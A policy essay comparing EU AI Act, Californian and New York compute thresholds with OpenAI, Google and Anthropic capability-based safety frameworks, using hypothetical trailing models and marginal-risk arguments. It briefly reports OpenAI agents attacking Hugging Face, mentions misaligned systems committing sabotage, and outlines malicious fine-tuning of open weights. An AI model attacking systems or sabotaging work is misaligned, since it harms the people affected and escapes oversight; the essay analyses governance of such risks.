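On the Commission's reading, Alder's provider has a good argument. Systemic risks are specific to high-impact capabilities, which are those of the most advanced models. Alder is two years behind those models, so it has no high-impact capabilities and therefore no systemic risk. In its guidelines, the Commission describes this as an appropriate way to contest the classification, and the provider would not have to show that Alder is harmless. The Commission asks for actual or forecast benchmark results and strongly advises adding other information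 relevant to capability, such as the number of parameters and the training techniques.

A provider can remove its model from the systemic-risk class by showing that the model is less capable than its rivals. The Commission does not accept safeguards as grounds for removal, because it considers the risk still present and in need of continuous management.

The Commission would have some grounds for refusing. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission will also consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, although three times the threshold is not much when the largest training runs of 2028 may use thousands of times that amount.

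The word "exceptionally" is a better ground for rejecting the rebuttal by Alder's provider. On the median forecast from 2025, there could be about 165 models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations by the end of 2028. If trailing the leaders were enough to rebut the presumption, most of their providers could do so, and rebuttal would hardly be exceptional. Alder's distance from the leaders also seems an odd fit for one of its "specific characteristics", because that distance grows when other companies release better models and Alder stays the same. These points come from the text of the Act, which takes precedence over the guidelines. But the Commission's own account of high-impact capabilities supports Alder's provider, which would probably win.

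The provider must comply while the Commission decides. If the Commission decides in the provider's favor, the duties end when the provider hears the decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

### A former leader with the same abilities

Another hypothetical model, Cedar, has exactly Alder's abilities and was trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. It was among the best in the world in September 2026. Cedar's provider notified the Commission that year and had no case for a rebuttal. By 2028 Cedar is as far behind the best models as Alder.

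Article 52 gives Cedar no obvious way to leave the class. A provider can present its arguments "with its notification", and Cedar's provider sent its notification two years ago. Only providers whose models the Commission has individually designated have a right to ask for reassessment. The guidelines also treat a model as the same model throughout its development, sale and use. On a literal reading, then, Cedar stays in the class even though Alder, which has identical abilities, can leave it.

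The Commission may not apply the Act this way. It must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, which could include removing old models, and Hobbhahn and colleagues assume that raising the cut-off removes models. The literal reading is better for safety, though almost by accident, because it continues to cover a dangerous model after that model stops leading. It does not address the same abilities in another developer's newer model.

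### Whether the Commission could designate Alder

The Commission can still designate a model after accepting a rebuttal, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a panel of scientific experts. The criteria are in Annex XIII of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*. They include the model's number of parameters, data, training compute, types of input and output, capability evaluation results, autonomy and the tools it can use.

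If the Commission relied on capability alone, it would have the same difficulty as before. It would have to find that a model's capabilities are equivalent to high-impact ones, and it has said that the standard for high-impact capabilities changes with the most advanced models. It could use evaluations of hacking ability as evidence, but they would have to show that the model ranks among the most advanced.

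The Commission can also designate a model because of its reach. Article 51 allows designation for an equivalent "impact" as well as for equivalent capabilities. Under Annex XIII, the Commission presumes a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to the model, and the number of registered end users counts too. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, treats significant impact through reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. So if Alder sells well, the Commission can designate it, however old its abilities are.

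However, a model's reach is a poor measure of its danger. If Alder's provider publishes the weights, the number of registered users may stay small while the number of actual users grows. A model with few users can also be dangerous, for example if a few hundred criminals run it on their own machines to attack hospitals.

The Commission has some room to argue that "impact" includes the harm a model makes possible, because Annex XIII lists factors to take into account without giving them weights. It could also point to public safety in the definition of systemic risk. But that definition also ties the risk to high-impact capabilities, as a provider would surely argue in court. If the Commission did designate Alder, the provider could ask for reassessment after six months by giving new reasons, and further progress by the leaders might well count as one.

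### The same abilities below the line

A third model, Birch, also matches the Astra of 2026, but its developer used better methods and needed only 4 × 10^24 FLOP. This is below the 10^25 line, so the law does not presume that Birch belongs to the class. Any model with high-impact capabilities belongs to the class whatever its compute, but Birch would not qualify if those capabilities were judged by rank. The guidelines also recognise only compute-based triggers for notification until the Commission adopts others. The Commission would therefore have to identify Birch on its own initiative and designate it for its reach. The provider's extra duties would begin only when it learned of the decision.

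The guidelines catch later improvements better than a count of pre-training compute alone would. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the large pre-training run as part of the same model, and the provider must track the total compute. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 come from the same company and the same base model, so they would count as one model with one running total. If Z.ai had won a rebuttal for GLM-5.2, the leap in exploit building would look like a substantial change that required a new notification, and the comparison with the leading models would start over.

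EU law is less likely to cover improvements made by another company. According to the European Commission's FAQ, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. If the base model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the company could use up to 3 × 10^24 without becoming a provider. Few developers come near that. DeepSeek used about 20% of the total training compute for its reasoning model R1 on post-training, according to *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025). That is a high share compared with earlier models, but only about a quarter of the compute used for the rest of R1's training.

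#### Training on another model's outputs

Birch could also have needed little training compute because its developer distilled it from a leader's model. Recital 111 counts the compute for "synthetic data generation" towards the total, but this covers only producing the outputs, which takes little. By the formula Erben and colleagues use, running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. A teacher model with 400 billion parameters could therefore generate ten billion tokens of training text for 8 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the 10^25 threshold.

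Erben and colleagues, who also advised the Commission as outside experts, would count even less compute. Their rule includes computation that updates the model's parameters or that depends on the particular model in training. It therefore counts the compute for running a teacher model that supplies detailed probabilities for each answer during distillation. It excludes the compute for generating a reusable set of synthetic text, because another developer could use the text just as well and nobody can easily tell which model wrote it. They acknowledge that this exclusion is hard to square with the recital. They also leave out the compute for training a fixed teacher, because nobody knows how to convert the teacher's contribution into operations.

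This way of counting compute is reasonable, but it lets a distilled model with a leading model's earlier abilities fall far below the threshold. Erben and colleagues concede that post-training with very little compute can improve the capabilities that matter for systemic risk, and they would let the regulator ask for details in such cases.

### Which way experts would move the European line

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. They think 10^25 covers too many models, including ones from earlier generations that "likely do not pose systemic risks", and that compute works best for identifying the ten to twenty most advanced models. If the threshold were 10^26, Alder's provider would no longer have to notify anyone.

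Their reasoning is consistent if the aim is to learn what is coming. They ask regulators to choose whether the line exists to find the first models that cross a threshold or every model at a certain level of capability. They note that the second aim would require lowering the line as algorithms improve. Their judgement about earlier generations looks weaker since the release of GLM-5.3. For dangerous models under the line, they fall back on designation, which has the limits described above.

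### The American state laws

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. The law separately defines a large frontier developer as a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

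California defines a frontier model by whether its training compute exceeds a fixed amount, not by how dangerous it is or how it compares with other models. A model can therefore qualify without being near the frontier. This definition leads to different errors from Europe's, because a provider can't argue that its model has fallen behind, and officials can't add a dangerous model that took less compute to train.

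| Model, all with the abilities of the best model of September 2026 | EU AI Act in late 2028 | California's definition of a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar: former leader, 2 × 10^26 FLOP | In the class, with no stated way out | Covered |
| Alder: new follower, 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Presumed in, but its provider could probably rebut | Not covered |
| Birch: new follower, 4 × 10^24 FLOP | Out, unless the Commission designates it | Not covered |

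The comparison would reverse for a new model that trailed the frontier but was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. California would cover it however far behind it was, while Europe might exempt it. A small company could train such a model and still fall outside California's large-developer category, although the company's size would not make the model less dangerous.

SB 53 has no special rule for distillation, so the compute used to train the teacher doesn't count towards the student. New York's legislature tried to address this in the RAISE Act. As passed in June 2025, the act covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute, as well as any model distilled from one of those if the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million. At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, so the clause would have covered students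 well below the main compute threshold. It would not have covered Birch, and applying it would have required proof of which model was the teacher.

New York then amended the act, which takes effect in January 2027, to bring it closer to California's, so the final rule may differ from the 2025 wording. Like California's, the 2025 category combined a fixed amount of compute with a fixed amount of money, so it defined models neither by their standing relative to the frontier nor by an absolute level of danger. Its distillation clause came closest to following a capability from one model to the next.

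Illinois's SB 315 also defines the models it covers by compute or developer size, so its category reflects neither an absolute danger threshold nor relative frontier status. Such a law misses a cheap distilled model unless it includes a clause to cover one, like New York's from 2025.

California does require a review of its definitions. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update them, and the legislature decides whether to act. The recommendations are meant to keep "frontier model" applying to models at the frontier, and "frontier developer" to companies that are themselves at the frontier. Such updates would gradually turn a fixed threshold into a relative one. As the largest training runs grow, the obvious recommendation will be to raise the threshold, as Erben and colleagues advised in Europe, and Cedar would then drop out of the Californian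 category too.

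## Rules triggered by capability, and their exceptions for what rivals have released

A rule can also be based on the dangerous capability itself. The largest AI companies use such rules in their voluntary safety frameworks, though the European and American laws above don't. Each rule has three parts: a threshold describing the capability, a test of whether a model has it, and the safeguards the developer must have in place if it does.

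Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High level in cybersecurity if it removes a bottleneck that limits how many attacks people can carry out, for example by finding and exploiting useful flaws automatically. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff record the test results in a Capabilities Report and the protections in a Safeguards Report. An internal group of safety leaders reviews both and advises the company's leadership, which decides. At High, the safeguards must be ready before outsiders can use the model. At Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, and must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

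GPT-6 Astra triggered this rule in August 2026. OpenAI paused two weeks of training aimed at deployment and put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Many research projects involving Astra or hacking also had to wait until they met a tougher security standard. OpenAI was responding to its agents' attack on Hugging Face as well as to the threshold.

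The trigger doesn't depend on how a model acquired its abilities. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's legal duties, notes that the Preparedness Framework does not rely on legal compute thresholds. If OpenAI had built Birch, the hypothetical model that falls below the European threshold, Birch would face the same rules as Astra.

### Which abilities the companies list

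Google sets each "critical capability level" in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) by identifying the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and the smallest set of abilities each one requires. It also sets an "alert threshold" below each level to warn staff before a model reaches that level. Version 3.1, from April 2026, added lower levels for harms that are significant but not severe.

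Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. It has four thresholds:

- helping people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon
- replacing the scarce experts needed to develop new ones
- being trusted with so much sensitive work that a misaligned system could commit lasting sabotage
- automating research, above all AI research

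None of the thresholds in Anthropic's table concerns hacking, the ability that made the company hold back Claude Mythos Preview.

OpenAI's published version dates from April 2025. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes newer practices, such as a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists twelve companies with such policies and identifies capability thresholds as a common element. The list includes Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, but not Z.ai, DeepSeek or any other Chinese developer. It predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy.

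### Deriving a threshold from a level of risk

A company that sets a capability threshold is also deciding, usually without saying so, how much risk is acceptable. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend making that decision first by setting a risk threshold, which directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm. American aviation rules, for example, allow failures that would prevent safe flight and landing at most once per billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators call a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

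The next step is a risk model, which traces how a capability could lead to harm. It shows at what level of capability the risk would exceed the limit and which safeguards would bring it back within the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, which developers mostly use for day-to-day decisions because capabilities are easier to test than risks.

As an invented example, suppose a government will accept a one-percentage-point increase in the yearly chance of a serious biological attack. Two groups attempt one each year, and each has a 0.5% chance of success without AI. A model that raises each group's chance to 1% reaches the limit, so the threshold belongs there. If safeguards block nine in ten attempts to get a model's help, the developer could release one that raises an unblocked group's chance to 5.5% and stay within the limit.

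The weak point in this calculation is the number of groups, which nobody knows. If there are twenty instead of two, the threshold without safeguards falls from 1% to 0.55%. Koessler and colleagues concede that estimates of AI risk are highly unreliable, and that a company with a risk limit has a reason to produce low estimates. They want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds without fully determining them. They also think regulators have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable, which seems right because the people who would bear the risk never agreed to a company's figure.

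In the example, it is unclear whether the extra percentage point is allowed for each model or for all models together. The companies' exceptions for rivals depend on the same question.

### Where the frameworks become relative

All three companies measure harm against a fixed point. OpenAI uses a 2021 baseline for novices and its researchers' 2024 output as the baseline for AI that speeds up AI research. Google uses a world without generative AI. Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons uses a world with only the best models of 2023.

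Companies choose which models to test partly by comparing them with other models. Google assesses a new frontier model before its first outside release, then assesses later versions if their abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier finding. For models behind the frontier, it says only that it "may" check whether an assessment is needed. Anthropic's Risk Reports, due every three to six months, cover all its publicly released models, whatever their rank. Between reports, Anthropic must analyse a newly released model only if it is significantly more capable than those already analysed.

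These comparisons are mostly with the company's own earlier models. This is reasonable when the old safeguards still apply, because a weaker model behind the same filters adds little risk. The comparison can mislead if the new model is better at one dangerous skill, or if the company publishes its weights, since users can then run it without the filters.

#### What a rival's release changes

OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks in the world had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this provision when it appeared.

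When Google judges whether a release is acceptable, it considers, among other factors, whether other public models are equally capable and have weaker protections, in which case the added risk "is likely low". It can also accept less protection against theft than it recommends if its security matches what others apply to similar models. Under its rules for accepting risk, Google can use either comparison without public notice or special approval.

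Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. Earlier versions had warned that this might change if rivals made no similar commitments. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others, such as keeping filters and security controls for models that could help make known weapons, from what it recommends for the whole industry but won't promise to do alone.

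Anthropic's reason is that total risk depends on what every developer does. It argues that if it stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. It admits that this situation hasn't arisen yet.

What remains of the promise to pause applies to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research:

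| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until it can make a strong safety argument, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed their protections, and delay until it can |
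| A competitor has such a model, or is close to one, without a strong safety argument | No commitment to delay |

The last row matters most for followers and is probably the most likely case. Anthropic doesn't say how many months make a lead significant. If American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei says, the promise in the first row may seldom apply, and once it does it may not last long. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations, but it doesn't promise to. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that the policy leaves it free to do so, and the six-week training delay it announced in November shows that it sometimes slows down by choice.

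### The case for marginal risk, and gpt-oss

These exceptions all rest on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. If a criminal can download a model that writes exploits, withholding an equally capable one does little to stop him, and it keeps a hospital from using that model to check its own software.

OpenAI's assessment of its gpt-oss models shows how a company can use the argument. In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Its ordinary tests put gpt-oss-120b below High in every category, but anyone can retrain an open-weight model, so those results weren't enough. OpenAI's researchers therefore retrained gpt-oss-120b as an attacker might, which they called malicious fine-tuning. They trained it on tasks related to making biological threats, with access to a web browser, and separately on capture-the-flag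 hacking challenges.

OpenAI then assessed the retrained gpt-oss-120b in both absolute and marginal terms. The model did worse than o3, which OpenAI had placed below High, so the company's safety group concluded that it didn't reach High in biology or hacking. For the marginal comparison, OpenAI ran the biology tests on other developers' open-weight models, which came close to the retrained model on most tests without any such training. The researchers concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological abilities of open models but wouldn't substantially advance them.

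This was a more careful test than most developers run, and it rightly compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models, since a closed model with equal abilities has filters that an attacker must get past. The decision also didn't depend on marginal risk alone. If OpenAI was right that the model stayed below the High threshold, its framework allowed the release whatever rivals had done.

The absolute finding is less reassuring than it sounds. On SecureBio's virology test, o3 scored about the same as GPT-5, which OpenAI began treating as High two days after it published the gpt-oss weights, so a model somewhat worse than o3 wasn't necessarily far below the level that worried OpenAI. The finding also relied on 2025 training methods. Post-training has since taken an existing base model much further, in GLM-5.3, so a finding about what retraining can achieve may go out of date while the weights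 are still in circulation.

If OpenAI had found the retrained model slightly above the High threshold, with the other open models just behind it, the absolute comparison would have been a reason against release, even though publishing the weights would still have added little by the marginal comparison.

### Many small steps

In this invented example, a group of novices has a 1% chance of succeeding at some attack. Developers release a series of open-weight models, each of which raises that chance by a further 0.8 percentage points. One regulator calls a release dangerous if it adds more than one point over the best model already available. Another calls it dangerous if it brings the total increase over the original 1% to more than three points. The table's last column assumes ten independent attempts a year.

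| Release | Chance of success per attempt | Added by this release | Added since the start | Chance of at least one success a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | – | – | 10% |
| First | 1.8% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 17% |
| Second | 2.6% | 0.8 | 1.6 | 23% |
| Third | 3.4% | 0.8 | 2.4 | 29% |
| Fourth | 4.2% | 0.8 | 3.2 | 35% |
| Tenth | 9.0% | 0.8 | 8.0 | 61% |

The regulator that compares each model with the previous one never objects, although the yearly chance of a successful attack rises from 10% to 61%. The regulator that compares each model with a fixed starting point stops the fourth release. If five developers take turns, with one model released every two months, the series takes 20 months, and each developer can truthfully report that its own releases added little.

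Actual progress is less even than this. A rule of the first kind might well have flagged GLM-5.3, which was a big jump over earlier open-weight models. Such a rule would be worst at catching slow, steady gains, and a developer could deliberately make its steps smaller by publishing a half-trained version first.

OpenAI's condition that its safeguards stay more protective than the rival's has a similar weakness. It stops OpenAI from going below the least protective developer, which may have no protection at all. Almost any filter is more protective than safeguards that users can remove, so once an open-weight model reaches a danger threshold, the condition restricts OpenAI very little. The condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase is stronger, but it has the small-steps problem if OpenAI measures the increase from the latest rival release. The changes OpenAI has announced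 since July, however, have been towards stricter safeguards.

### How good the replies are

The main reply is that withholding a model achieves little once its abilities are public. This is true in the earlier example of a shared attacker, who goes to the weakest holder. But a public model can still be hard to use. GLM-5.3, for example, has 320 billion parameters, which take up about 320 gigabytes at one byte each, far more memory than an ordinary laptop has. A novice could rent access from a host, but a polished service with the same abilities and no filters would still reach more people.

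The reply is much weaker when the danger is the developer's own system acting against people's wishes. Each such system is a separate chance of disaster, so a rival's careless system doesn't make a second one harmless. Google's framework partly reflects this, listing other companies' models as a factor in judging misuse but not in judging whether its safeguards against misaligned systems are good enough. Anthropic does the opposite, making its promise to delay depend on competitors specifically for models that automate AI research. Its reason is that a rival that automates research first could pull far ahead. But that concerns who should hold power, and it doesn't make Anthropic's own system safer.

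Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as taking account of the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Rivals' systems may well be unavoidable for any one company. But if five companies all reason this way, each treats the other four's systems as unavoidable and all five go ahead, though they could have avoided the risk by agreeing to wait.

The other reply is that a company can freeze the baseline at a date, as all three have done. A fixed baseline prevents small steps from hiding a crossing, because the company has to admit that the model is above the threshold. But the exceptions for rivals apply after the crossing, so a fixed baseline doesn't limit them. A company can call its model High and then relax the safeguards because a rival's model is High too.

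A fixed baseline also becomes outdated. A mediocre chatbot in 2030 may give a novice meaningful help compared with 2021 tools, even if better vaccines and stricter checks on DNA orders have made a biological attack harder by then. It makes sense to reset the baseline when a harm becomes harder to cause, but resetting it because the ability has become common would bring back the small-steps problem.

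Anthropic's policy has the best procedure for separating a model's absolute risk from its marginal contribution to risk. The company promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk that already exists. If risk across the industry is high and this small contribution is a major reason for going ahead, the Risk Report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board. Anthropic must also describe how its protections compare with its rivals' and what it has done to warn the public. These steps make the exception visible, but the people who approve it still answer to a company that wants to release its model.

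### Applying the trigger to every developer

If developers make exceptions to their rules because rivals have none, the obvious remedy is to give rivals the same rules. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they want something like this. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports OpenAI's view that international standards should cover both open and closed models. Anthropic thinks it would be best for third parties, probably through national regulation, to decide which developers must make a safety case and whether it is good enough.

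Around the start of December 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring companies to show adequate safeguards each time their models were about to pass a set capability limit, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI argued that common standards would remove the competitive penalty for taking more care than others. It left open who would enforce the limits.

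Its suggested measure is perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's published figures because they come from its internal code. Perplexity would probably also miss much of the difference between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, since that came from practice at tasks after pre-training. Assessments of followers would therefore depend almost entirely on the other evaluations.

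#### Who tests, and when

Government institutes already test open-weight models without a request from the developer, since anyone can download the weights. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 within 22 days of its release and published a summary nine days later. It published its assessment of GLM-5.3 about three weeks after the weights were released, and Japan's institute took about two months.

These tests show that a regulator doesn't need a foreign developer's cooperation to learn what its open-weight model can do. But the results come late. If CAISI had worked at the speed it did with GLM-5.2, Z.ai's two-week delay before publishing GLM-5.3's weights would have been too short to complete one government assessment, let alone act on it.

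Testing before release requires either the developer's agreement or some pressure. Sixteen companies, including Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to set thresholds for intolerable risk. A government can also make testing a condition of selling a model to its agencies or hosting it on commercial clouds within its borders. Neither measure stops a developer abroad from putting the weights online.

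A test result showing that a model is dangerous is still useful after the weights are public, although no response to it can remove the copies people already have. Cloud companies and model-sharing sites can stop offering the model, which puts it out of reach of people who can't run it themselves. Defenders can use the model to look for the flaws it finds most easily. Other governments learn what to expect from the developer's next release and can ask for earlier access to it.

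#### Burden, competition and openness

Computing costs aren't the main obstacle to assessing a model. Ten full attempts by GLM-5.2 at one of AISI's simulated networks cost less than $500. Staff cost more, as do biology tests and attempts to retrain a model the way an attacker would. OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss relied on one of the best training operations in the industry, which a start-up couldn't reproduce. If a thorough assessment cost $200,000, it would add about 0.3% to the cost of a $70 million training run, but about 29% to the cost of a $700,000 one.

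Anthropic wants regulators to spare smaller developers unnecessary paperwork. That is fair to most small companies, but an exemption based on size would also cover a small company with a dangerous model. Testing in two stages would be better. A public institute could run cheap automated tests on any model a developer plans to publish, and only a model that came near a danger threshold would need an expensive full assessment. Google already uses light automated checks to decide whether its own models need a full assessment. The cheap tests have to measure dangerous skills directly, not general ability.

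Competition is a harder problem, because the leading companies know the most about testing and would have the most influence over the tests. If a standard used figures that only OpenAI can calculate, its competitors would depend on OpenAI to judge them. This is a reason to give the work to institutes like CAISI and AISI, which already run their own tests on models from several countries. These institutes have national interests too, so it helps that several governments test the same models.

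The main drawback of a universal trigger is its effect on openness. Because filters and monitoring don't work on a model that people run themselves, a rule that requires effective safeguards above a danger threshold amounts to a ban on publishing weights above it, and supporters should say so. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that, three days after GLM-5.3's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open-weight models with near-leading hacking skills. OpenAI sells closed models and would gain from such a ban. Google's framework includes an exception that allows the company to accept weaker security if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

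The strength of the case for a ban depends on the harm. The Lawfare columnist who calls the fight to keep such models from criminals unwinnable was writing about hacking, where a required delay before publication, long enough for a government test and a round of repairs, might keep most of the benefit of open weights. Google's security recommendations make a similar distinction. They cite automated defence as a reason not to demand the most expensive protection for models that help hackers, and the difficulty of defending against some weapons as a reason to worry about leaked weights in biology. A few months' delay would do little against a known pathogen, because the defences take years to build. A rule triggered by biological capability would have to keep the weights private until those defences exist, even if the leader loses its advantage long before then.
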